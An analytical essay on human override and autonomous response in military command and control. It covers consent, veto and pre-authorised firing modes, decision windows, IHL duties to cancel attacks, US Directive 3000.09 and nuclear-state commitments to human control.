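# Human override and autonomous response in military command and control: where the line falls and how command transfer can be specified

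## What an override is and where the line can be drawn

Command and control is the military term for how commanders decide what their forces will do and direct them as they do it. For most of history people did all of this work, but for some decades machines have done part of it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists four familiar examples: the Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range; the US Navy's Aegis combat system; the Patriot air-defence missile; and loitering munitions like the Harpy, drones that circle over an area until they find a target to dive on. Under defined conditions, each can select and attack a target without a person firing each shot.

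An autonomous response is an action that a system selects and carries out without a further human decision. An override is a human act that stops, changes or replaces what a system is doing or is about to do. Many weapons allow both, which can make it unclear whether a human decided to fire. For example, a gun may fire on its own when an officer could have prevented it but didn't. Whether the officer decided to fire needs an answer because international humanitarian law (IHL, the law governing conduct in armed conflict) places its duties on people and states, and because a navy needs to know whom to train and for what.

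### Between detection and impact

The engagement sequence is the series of steps from detecting an object to identifying, selecting and striking it. A common American version has six steps: find, fix (establish where the target is), track, target (choose it and match a weapon to it), engage, and assess (check what the strike did). In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue that autonomy belongs to these steps and not to a weapon as a whole. They worry much less about a machine that tracks a target a person has already identified than about one that finds the target itself and then hands the tracking to a person. Both arrangements split the work between human and machine, so both could be described as "partly autonomous".

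People also divide the human side of the work into command and control. Command is the authority to decide what forces do, with responsibility for the result. Control is the direction of a particular activity or machine as it carries out a decision. Australian doctrine, which *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses as its model, gives a commander responsibility, authority and accountability, and treats control as a narrower authority over part of what subordinate organisations do. An override is usually an act of control, performed by someone at a console. The commander may be on another deck or in another country, and may have made the important decisions the day before.

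Human control is also described by a person's place in relation to the "loop", the cycle of decisions that leads to a strike. *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood 2026) gives the usual three positions. With a human in the loop, a person takes a direct part in the system's decision-making. With a human on the loop, the system carries out engagements without needing human input, but a person can override it throughout. With the human out of the loop (Wood writes "off"), nobody can guide or override the system after launch. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli 2026) quotes a stricter definition, in which an out-of-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force "without any human input or interaction". Almost no weapon meets that definition literally, since a person has to launch it and, before that, load it with some description of a target.

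No US rule requires a human in the loop, as *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out. Phrases like "human in the loop" are so familiar that officials often cite such a rule anyway.

### What happens if the human does nothing

The loop phrases describe where a person stands in relation to the system, but it is often more useful to know what the system will do if that person stays silent. There are three possibilities.

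In consent mode, the system acts only if a human approves, so it does nothing if the human doesn't respond. In veto mode, it acts unless a human objects in time, so it goes ahead if there is no response. In pre-authorised mode, a human sets limits beforehand and the system acts within them without waiting for approval or objection, so a lack of response during the engagement doesn't affect whether it acts.

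The modes correspond only roughly to in, on and out of the loop. A crew can leave a gun in pre-authorised mode and still have a switch that turns it off, which might put them on the loop by Wood's definitions. A system's capabilities also need not determine its mode. The US counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system, a radar-directed Gatling gun, can engage targets without human supervision, yet according to *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, an article on teams of soldiers and machines, doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement. The gun works in consent mode because of that rule, and a change to the rule could put it in another mode the same day. Air-defence crews already change settings in this way under the order "weapons hold". The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* proposes extending the order to autonomous systems in crowded cities, where a human would have to authorise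 every engagement under "hold".

### Four acts that people call an override

The common reassurance that "the operator can override it" covers at least four different acts. The operator might refuse a proposed action before it begins, abort one already under way (such as a drone's final approach), switch off the whole system, or take over and fly or aim by hand from then on.

A system can allow one of these acts and rule out another. The crew of a ship's gun can refuse to let it fire and can usually switch it off, but they can't call back shells that have left the barrel. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), operators of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, did most of the piloting but had to give up control to the munition's own guidance at the final dive. If a drone has lost its radio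 link, its operator can perform none of the four acts, even if the control panel offers them.

The acts also have different consequences. Refusing one shot stops only that shot, while switching the gun off removes the ship's protection against everything else in the air. An officer who doubts a single radar track may therefore have to choose between letting the gun fire on it and giving up that protection. Taking over, which looks like the strongest form of control, only helps someone who can do the machine's job by hand and knows the situation well enough to start in the middle.

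Official and academic lists tend to group these together. Hepworth and colleagues, summarising earlier work on human control, say that a supervisor must be able to change the system's operating parameters, deactivate it, or prevent it from engaging a particular target. Because of the "or", a designer could meet this requirement with an off switch alone. The US Defense Department's requirements, as Wood quotes them, include clear procedures for operators to "activate and deactivate system functions", but that wording doesn't by itself guarantee anyone the power to refuse one target while the system goes on defending against the rest.

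### Three candidate lines

Suppose we want to sort a system's actions into those that count as a human's decision and those that don't. This is shorthand. Lundgren and Wood regard it as settled that machines only "execute processes" and never decide anything in the sense that matters to law or ethics. If they are right, we are sorting shots by which human decision covers them and how long beforehand someone made it. There are three obvious places to draw the line.

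One place to draw the line is at the start of the action, so that a strike belongs to the person who sets it off. This is close to how most people think about pulling a trigger. Its weakness is that the start could be either the deployment or the shot, and anyone who draws the line here has to say which. A person may switch on a patrol of drones, for example, and one of the drones may fire hours later. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, identifies the period after a human deploys an autonomous weapon as the important feature, because the weapon can then apply force without direct human approval.

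Another way to draw the line is by whether a human could still have stopped the action, regardless of who began it. The live-override view rests on this idea and holds that a human must be able to intervene until the weapon takes effect. But this test is ambiguous because "override" can refer to different acts. A crew that can switch off its gun but can't refuse an individual target passes if "override" means shutting down the weapon, but not if it means rejecting a particular target.

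The remaining candidate is the setting of limits. An action is a human's if a human fixed in advance what the system may attack, where and for how long, and the system stayed within those limits. Wood defends this line with the example of a thermostat. The owner of an office sets it to 72°F, and it then turns the heating up and down all day without further instruction. Wood adds that it would make no difference if the owner could reach the dial only early in the morning. The temperature at three in the afternoon would still be the owner's doing, and so would any harm it caused to a visitor the owner had forgotten to allow for. Applied to weapons, this is the prior-judgement view, on which human judgement exercised before activation, within set limits, is enough.

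The thermostat example shows that control does not require a live override. It is less useful for judging how tight the limits need to be, because 72°F is a very exact instruction. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The brigade set limits, but it is unclear whether they allow the swarm to hunt for single tanks nearby that supposedly belonged to the formation.

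### One missile and three settings

The US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, which defends warships against anti-ship missiles, is a good example because the same equipment can work in more than one way. A Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes how the system combines detections from separate radars, sensors that pick up an enemy's emissions, and equipment that tells friend from foe. From these it builds a single track for each object, ranks the threats and speeds up the assignment of weapons. These steps are the same whatever the setting.

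In consent mode, the system shows the operator a recommendation to engage and waits. If the operator presses nothing, the ship doesn't fire. The training text describes the system in this use as a decision aid that goes as far as recommending when to shoot and which weapon to use.

A veto mode would be halfway between the two settings the text describes. The same recommendation would appear with a countdown, and the gun would fire at zero unless the operator pressed "hold".

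In the training text's automatic mode, the system carries out the whole response, whether by firing weapons, jamming the missile's radar, releasing decoys, or some combination of these. This is pre-authorised mode, in which people still shape the response but do so beforehand. Another training text, *Fire Control Systems*, explains that operators on Aegis ships write "doctrine statements", which define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. To take an invented example, a statement might cover any object that is low, very fast, heading for the ship and giving no friendly reply. The missile meets these conditions, so the ship fires.

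Here is how the candidate lines sort the same shot at the same missile:

| Setting | Who starts the shot? | Who can still stop it? | Who set its limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The operator | The operator, by refusing or by doing nothing | People, beforehand |
| Veto | The system | The operator, until the countdown ends | People, beforehand |
| Pre-authorised | The system | Nobody, short of switching the system off in time | People, beforehand |

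If the line depends on who starts the shot, the ship passes from human to machine decision between consent and veto. If it depends on whether a human can stop the shot, the change comes between veto and pre-authorised. If it depends on limits, the decision stays human throughout. This last result should worry defenders of the limits line a little, because if any limits will do, every programmed weapon counts as under human decision. They need a standard for good limits before the line can separate one weapon from another.

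A ship may also have its weapons in different modes at the same time. The close-in gun is the last layer of defence, for missiles that get past the longer-range defences. A third training text, *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, describes both an automatic and a manual mode for the gun against air attack. A captain could reasonably keep the long-range missiles in consent mode and leave the gun in automatic.

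### Why the boundary is narrow

If the operator of the ship in veto mode has twelve seconds, that might be enough to look at the track, notice that it is climbing like an airliner, and press "hold". If the next object appears much closer in, the operator might have only one second. The settings and the button are unchanged, and the manual still describes a weapon under human supervision, but the operator has lost the chance to say no, which was the human's only role in veto mode. The decision window is the time between the first warning a human gets and the last moment at which an override can still work. As it shrinks to nothing, veto mode becomes autonomous response without anyone deciding that it should.

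It is hard to tell from the outside whether a silent operator looked and agreed or was still turning towards the screen. In both cases the log would show an alert, no objection, and a shot.

In consent mode, by contrast, if the operator doesn't approve in time, the gun doesn't fire and the missile hits the ship. Short windows therefore give crews a strong reason to switch from consent to veto, even though a veto is least useful when there is little time to use it. Something like this may have happened across whole classes of weapon. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air-defence systems, argues that decades of building and using automated air defences have gradually eroded meaningful human control in specific situations.

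During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the operator was nominally in control but "functioned as a witness", with less than ten seconds between detection and impact.

A crew that can't stop one shot can still turn the gun off before the next, and an officer who knows that warnings will be short can choose a different mode beforehand. People therefore seem to keep some control, but they exercise it by setting limits ahead of time. Those decisions may be good ones, yet the crew still lacks the live veto that the setting appears to offer.

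### What the labels leave out

Better labels are of limited use if the boundary can move while the label stays the same. Under what Lundgren and Wood call the "standard view", the most widely shared definition, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input. The US version expressly includes weapons that operators can override. The ship's gun therefore counts as autonomous in both veto and pre-authorised modes, so the label doesn't show whether anyone could have stopped the shot.

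The British government used to define autonomy much more strictly, reserving "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, told a parliamentary inquiry that the broad definition covers weapons that already exist, while the strict one seems to cover only some highly sophisticated future AI. For example, Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, notes that the Phalanx in automatic mode can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision, yet British doctrine, since withdrawn, classed it as "automated". Lundgren and Wood think the strict definition served a political aim, since it let the government reject autonomous weapons while keeping the ones it had.

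Even an agreed definition could be applied either to what a machine can do or to what its owners let it do. Descriptions of Anduril's Altius drone have fitted all three modes. According to Just Security, it can carry out a whole mission by itself. The company has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", which suggests a veto. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, which is consent. An inspector could not determine from the airframe which mode was in use on a given day.

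There is also some doubt about what the label "autonomous" should cover. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should include the software that selects targets and assigns weapons to them, not just the drone. On that view, a system could be autonomous even if a person approved every launch, if software had already chosen the targets and weapons.

Lundgren and Wood propose replacing the single definition with a plain base, to which people add the details their purpose requires. They discuss ten kinds of detail, including which steps of the engagement sequence run autonomously, whether the target is a person or an object, and whether the weapons fly in swarms. The scheme is sensible and would have prevented some of the confusion over the Phalanx. None of the ten details is the time available for a human to intervene. Lundgren and Wood say their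 list is open, so someone could add it, but the entry would have to be a range of times that changes with the missile's speed and the distance at which the ship first detects it.

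## The case that a human must be able to stop the system until it strikes

On the live-override view, if the decision window is too short for a human to stop a strike, the military should slow the weapon down, use another one or hold its fire.

The best-known campaigner on this side is Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the coalition counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. It asks for rules that guarantee "meaningful human control" and for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also worries that diplomats are so focused on compliance with existing law that they are neglecting the wider importance of human control.

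Meaningful human control is a looser requirement than a live override. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, admit that even its supporters disagree about what it requires. It could mean that a person must launch the weapon or, as *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* suggests, that someone must monitor it until impact and perhaps be able to abort. The live-override view takes the second, more demanding reading. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapt a scale of five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. A defender of live override can't accept less human control than the fourth level, at which a program selects and engages targets while a human supervisor "retains the power to override its choices and abort the attack".

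Maya Brehm comes close to the same demand in *Targeting people* (2019), a paper for the British campaign organisation Article 36. According to Brehm, existing law requires an attacker to be in a position to assess the expected civilian harm and to suspend or cancel the attack if that harm would be disproportionate.

### The duty to cancel or suspend

The legal argument starts from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 lists the precautions attackers must take to protect civilians. Paragraph 2(a) binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must check that the target is military, choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive harm. Under paragraph 2(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection,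 or that the civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. The United States never ratified the Protocol. However, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts the duty to cancel as customary law, which also binds states that haven't joined the treaty.

Paragraph 2(b) doesn't say who must act. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, reads it as placing a personal obligation on every member of the armed forces who learns something during an operation that the planners didn't know. Quéguiner gives the example of a tank driver ordered to fire on a bridge who sees a crowd of fleeing civilians sheltering under it. Some lawyers would leave the judgement to commanders, because a driver can't know how much the bridge matters to the whole operation. Quéguiner replies that the driver must at least hold fire until the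 civilians have left or someone confirms the order in light of the new information.

The duty can also continue after launch. NATO said at a briefing in April 1999, during its bombing of Yugoslavia, that a pilot had attacked a radar site and then noticed a church nearby. The pilot steered the weapon off the target and let it explode in some woods. Quéguiner takes the rule to imply that instructions issued before an attack can never be final, because whoever carries them out may discover that they were wrong.

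In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC extends this reasoning to autonomous weapons. If advance instructions aren't enough and users must be able to cancel an attack, designers must let them monitor the situation and deactivate the weapon in time. The ICRC adds that some weapons may be too fast for anyone to intervene. If an attacker could feasibly use another weapon that allows intervention and so reduces civilian harm, the law may require the attacker to use it.

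The weak point in the argument is the phrase "becomes apparent". Nothing becomes apparent to a crew with no view of the target, so the phrase, read literally, would let a commander escape the duty by watching less. The ICRC answers that there is also a duty to gather information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. But "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, and the ICRC also describes paragraph 2(b) as a duty to do everything feasible to cancel. A commander therefore doesn't breach it by failing to cancel an attack that is impossible to stop.

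### Artillery shells and mines

Gunners have always fired shells they couldn't recall, and Article 57 didn't make artillery unlawful. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) makes this point with missiles and field cannon. It quotes a remark from the primer *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) that projectile weapons have been impossible to abort "since the first time a human hurled a rock in anger". On Jensen's reading, the attacker has to keep checking, and cancel if necessary, up to the moment of launch. A duty to cancel therefore doesn't by itself require that cancelling always be possible.

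Defenders of live override can reply that a person chose the shell's target and that the shell lands soon afterwards. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) cites a comparison between two radar-homing weapons. A person directs the American HARM missile at a radar, and the missile has only a short flight to find it. The Israeli Harpy can spend two and a half hours searching, including for radars that nobody had located before launch.

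Suppose a shell is in the air for 40 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 550 metres in that time, so an observer who checked the surroundings just before it was fired has probably seen most of what could drive into danger. In two and a half hours, the same car covers 125 kilometres.

This answers the artillery comparison well, but it doesn't fully support the live-override view. It shows that a long search for unknown targets needs some safeguard that a shell doesn't, which could be a live override or a shorter search over a smaller area. The two differences, time in flight and who picks the target, also don't always go together. A cruise missile may fly for an hour towards a target that a person chose, while a ship's gun in automatic mode picks its own target and hits it within seconds.

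Mines fit this argument less easily. The ICRC regards them as rudimentary autonomous weapons, because a person or vehicle sets them off without anyone approving the explosion. When states restricted contact mines at sea in 1907, they required designs that would become harmless if the user lost control of them. This protected shipping without anyone having to watch the mines. Even the ICRC doesn't insist on a live override for every modern autonomous weapon. If users can't intervene in time, it accepts a similar safeguard instead, in which the weapon must have an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates it.

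Jensen concedes that autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, based on evidence from outside or from their own sensors, but he denies that a human has to do it. The Harpy already works partly in this way, because it breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting. But that mechanism responds only to the loss of the signal, so it would not stop the attack if a school bus parked beside a radar that was still transmitting.

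### Who answers for the strike?

If engineers solved the school-bus problem and machines could cancel unlawful attacks as reliably as pilots do, defenders of human control would need an argument that doesn't depend on machines making more mistakes. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) makes such an argument, opposing autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people do. The Stop Killer Robots coalition appeals to responsibility. Its March 2026 statement to diplomats, *Box V*, argues that people can't truly answer for what a weapon does unless they have meaningful control over it.

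People who make this argument worry about a case that Horowitz and Scharre describe, in which a weapon that complies with the law when it works properly fails and strikes the wrong target. People designed, tested and deployed the weapon, but none of them chose that target. We don't usually blame people for things they couldn't prevent. So, according to the argument, if nobody could have stopped the weapon after launch, nobody is responsible for the strike.

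But the commander could have prevented the strike by not launching the weapon. Someone who drops a brick from a roof can't call it back, but we still hold that person responsible for where it lands. Wood distinguishes systems that extend a user's will from systems to which the user hands over the decision, and argues that a weapon nobody can recall may still extend the user's will. Jensen adds that "those who plan or decide" includes commanders at every level and the people who develop and approve weapons, so there is no accountability gap. The treaty's drafting history partly supports him. The Swiss delegation complained that the phrase might burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors, but most delegations wanted one provision to cover every situation, including close combat led by junior officers.

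The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* raises another objection by treating responsibility and control as separate questions. Control must affect what the system does, whereas responsibility matters after an attack has gone wrong. An army could name an officer to take the blame for every drone without making any of them easier to stop.

These objections don't fully answer the worry. Suppose a commander makes every check that a careful officer should, then launches a drone that hits a lorry full of refugees two hours later. The commander is responsible for the launch, but the launch was careful, and most crimes require intent. Jensen discusses Laura Dickinson's proposal to rely more on administrative inquiries and sanctions, partly for this reason. By contrast, a supervisor who saw the lorry on a screen and let the drone carry on would bear heavy responsibility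 for the strike.

The main disagreement is over whether the refugees' deaths reveal a gap in responsibility or were a terrible accident. Artillery causes accidents too, and sometimes no one can be legally punished for them. But if armies send out more weapons that search on their own for hours, there may be more deaths of this kind, which seems a fair reason for concern even if the problem is old.

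Adding a supervisor could also put the blame on the wrong person. Jensen retells a scenario by Merel Ekelhof in which an F-16 pilot can't see the target because of bad weather. The pilot has to trust the planners who validated the target, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system. The pilot could refuse to release the bomb, but has almost no independent information to justify refusing. A drone supervisor with a stop button and a poor picture of the target would be in much the same position. The responsibility argument therefore supports live override only where the supervisor knows enough to use it.

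### What can change after launch

A decision to attack that was right at launch can be wrong by the time of the strike. The ICRC points out that a soldier can surrender or fall wounded within seconds, and nobody may attack that soldier from then on. A civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry troops is a military target only while the army uses it that way. The risk of such changes grows with the size of the search area and the length of the mission, and is greater in or near cities.

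Article 36 (2015) concludes that a single attack must be limited in time and space, because humans must apply the law to each attack in its own circumstances. Without those limits, a commander could switch on a weapon in the morning and treat everything it struck that day as one attack, covered by one decision.

Sari argues that a commander may lack essential facts even if nothing changes after launch. To judge whether civilian harm would be excessive, someone has to know which tank the weapon will strike and what is next to it. If the weapon selects the tank an hour after launch, nobody can make that judgement before launch. The ICRC wants users to satisfy themselves before activation that every possible strike would be lawful. Sari thinks they can't fully meet their duties then, because some apply only once the weapon has found a particular target.

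Sari sees three ways to comply. The weapon could send what it detects to a person who makes the judgement, which would slow the attack. The weapon could make the judgement itself, but Sari considers current AI incapable of weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Or programmers could make the weapon disengage whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property, which would severely reduce its usefulness. Only the first option has a person decide after launch, so the argument from changed circumstances is strong evidence that some check must operate after launch, but weaker evidence that a person must perform it.

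The argument is strongest for a weapon that searches for vehicles on public roads, where civilians come and go. It is much weaker for a ship's gun firing at a missile over open sea, because little can change in the few seconds before impact.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments have made their strongest promises of human control for nuclear weapons, the most destructive weapons they have. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects commitments from seven nuclear-armed states, all except North Korea and Israel. Several come from papers for the review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), where members periodically assess how the treaty is working.

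| State | Main documents or occasions | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Joint NPT paper, August 2022; Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022; NPT report, May 2026 | A human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy, June 2022; joint NPT paper, August 2022 | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times |
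| France | Joint NPT paper, August 2022, noted again in its report to the 2026 conference | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| China | Xi–Biden meeting, November 2024; arms control white paper, November 2025 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and over all relevant weapons systems |
| Russia | Report to the 2026 NPT conference | A decisive role for human involvement and judgement, with strict oversight by the highest leadership |
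| India | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | Human control of decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Submission on a UN resolution about military AI | Support for meaningful human control over decisions on nuclear use |

The promises differ in scope. A promise about "the decision to use" nuclear weapons would allow software to detect an apparent attack, assess it and recommend retaliation, as long as a leader then approved. The American, British and French wording also covers actions critical to "informing" the decision, which include some of the work before approval. The United States has also put versions of the principle into domestic rules. A 2024 White House framework, which DiNapoli quotes, barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from those critical actions. Congress wrote into the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise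 the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. In a May 2026 report, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases".

None of these commitments amounts to a full live override. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, and the nuclear powers haven't promised to make that possible. They have promised something closer to consent mode, which before launch is stricter than a veto but after launch offers no protection. Consent mode suits a weapon whose mistaken use could be catastrophic better than it suits a ship's last defence against a missile. The nuclear case therefore supports human control over the decision to fire more than human control until impact.

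As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to enforce human control. At the 2026 NPT conference, proposals to keep humans in control of nuclear command "initially enjoyed unusually broad support", according to Sethi and Samudra (2026). Only Russia opposed the earlier drafts' language on AI in nuclear command, InDepthNews (2026) reported, but negotiators then dropped it.

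Pressure for something firmer has continued outside the treaty. On 16 July 2026, an assembly in Rome of more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders, adopted a declaration on AI and nuclear war (European Leadership Network, *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, 2026). In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the Arms Control Association calls on the major nuclear powers to commit formally to human control, ideally in a binding agreement. It also suggests talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

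## The case that judgement before launch is enough

On the prior-judgement view, a strike can be a person's decision even if nobody can stop it, as long as someone decided beforehand what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. Planning staff may have hours to decide this, with maps, intelligence reports and a lawyer present, whereas an operator who has to refuse a shot may have only seconds. An April article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that "meaningful" is too vague a word for the human control people want, which should rest on "deliberate, conscious judgment". A careful planning meeting might meet that standard more easily than an operator's hurried look at a screen.

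A live override also needs a working radio link, which an enemy can jam. A former Pentagon official argues in War on the Rocks that the war in Ukraine showed why armies need AI-enabled weapons, since electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. If every weapon had to abort its attack when it lost contact, a jammer would be a cheap defence against all of them.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, relies on human judgement and doesn't require a live override. It bans no type of weapon but, according to Lawfare, sets out when a weapon needs an extra layer of review. The Defense Department signed the first version on 21 November 2012. The former official, whose office later rewrote it, calls it the first policy on autonomous weapons anywhere and recalls that people misread it in opposite ways. Campaign groups seemed to think the Pentagon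 secretly had killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon thought the directive prohibited autonomous weapons.

The latest public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who ran the responsible Pentagon office at the time, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, referred to "a human operator", while the 2023 definition refers only to "an operator". This edit is less worrying than it looks because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

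The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must leave the people who command and operate it room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a military uses the weapon. Some of the judgement can come long before launch. Senior officials who review a design check that it allows for human judgement in "the envisioned planning and employment processes", which could include people who never see the target.

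The directive sorts weapons into categories according to who selects the target:

| Category | What the weapon can do once activated | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Select and engage targets, while an operator can step in and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable | Yes, except for some defensive uses against equipment |
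| Autonomous without such supervision | Select and engage targets with no further operator intervention | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

Semi-autonomous weapons include "fire and forget" missiles, which find their target after launch and which an operator cannot always stop. These missiles qualify if the crew uses tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the targets the operator chose, so the definition depends on a person choosing the target before launch. That choice has to be fairly exact, because a "specific target group" means something like a particular flotilla. An order to attack any tank of a certain model would not be specific enough, and a weapon that chose its own tanks under such an order would count as autonomous.

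Autonomous weapons that need senior review go through it twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers look at the risk to people and objects that aren't targets, the tests against a realistic enemy, the operators' training and the legal review. If engineers later make substantial changes to the algorithms, or commanders want to use the weapon on different targets or in different surroundings, the process starts again. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole process "in cases of urgent military need".

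The defensive exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones by shooting at incoming equipment. A gun that defends a warship against missiles would fit. The exemption applies to attacks that are "time-critical" or so numerous that they could overwhelm the defence. It therefore requires an operator who can intervene in the situations that leave the least time to do so. The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions, cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms.

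The most important requirement for the prior-judgement view applies when a weapon can't complete its engagement within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. The weapon must then end the engagement or get more input from an operator before it continues. If it has lost its link, it can't get that input, so it has to stop.

This is a sensible rule, but it is hard to tell how well the system around it works. According to a 2019 congressional research report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), no weapon was known to have gone through senior review. The Pentagon wouldn't tell campaigners whether that had changed, and DefenseScoop (2023) reported that it still would not discuss its reviews nine months after the new version took effect. Officials also still cite the non-existent rule requiring a human in the loop, and one quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy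 Is Up For Debate* attributed it to the directive itself.

### The overdue revision and the new command

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The administration issued the memorandum on 5 June 2026, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a critical notice from the American privacy group EPIC. The deadline was therefore 3 September. As of early December, no new version appears to be public, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished one.

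The memorandum doesn't settle which way the revision should go. It calls for faster adoption of AI that respects the chain of command, and Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, observe that it leaves accountability with that chain and not with outside regulators. These points fit the prior-judgement view. But the memorandum also requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". A strict reading would rule out a weapon nobody can reach after launch, while on a looser reading, fixing the software before the next mission would be enough.

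In July, Just Security argued that the directive's definitions need an update more than an overhaul. It first called for a clearer definition of "specific target group", which would settle whether the term still covers a tank formation that has scattered. It also recommended that the directive address AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders. At present, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous when software finds, ranks and suggests targets, as long as an operator decides which ones to select. Such a system avoids senior review even if its operators accept nearly every suggestion.

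Congress may push the policy towards live override. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a committee draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June. The draft would write the human-judgement standard and the review process into law, and would require methods for intervention or termination, fail-safes that allow manual control, and enough monitoring data for human supervisors. The current directive already requires clear procedures for switching system functions off, and a way to disengage or deactivate deployed AI systems that behave in unintended ways. But only its definition of operator-supervised weapons specifies that an operator must be able to do this during an engagement.

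Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the US military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), on a level with the headquarters that run American operations in Europe and the Pacific. A memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and plans for the command to begin work by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

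The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large, affordable unmanned forces quickly. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, describes it as a response to a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology. But the directive also makes combatant commanders responsible for ensuring that nobody uses or modifies an autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories without approval. If that rule survives the revision, the new commander will have to both speed up the spread of these weapons and enforce the limits on them.

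The prior-judgement view relies heavily on checks before launch, so it matters whether there are enough staff to do them. Congress's auditors found that the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (reported in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The year's budget request would cut the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The directive relies on that office to set standards for realistic tests.

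### From control to command

Hepworth and colleagues' theory could support this way of using machines. They propose "meaningful human command", in which a person sets the purpose and the bounds, and the machine works out the rest. They think "meaningful human control" is the wrong goal because close supervision removes most of the benefit of autonomy and gives the enemy a link to attack.

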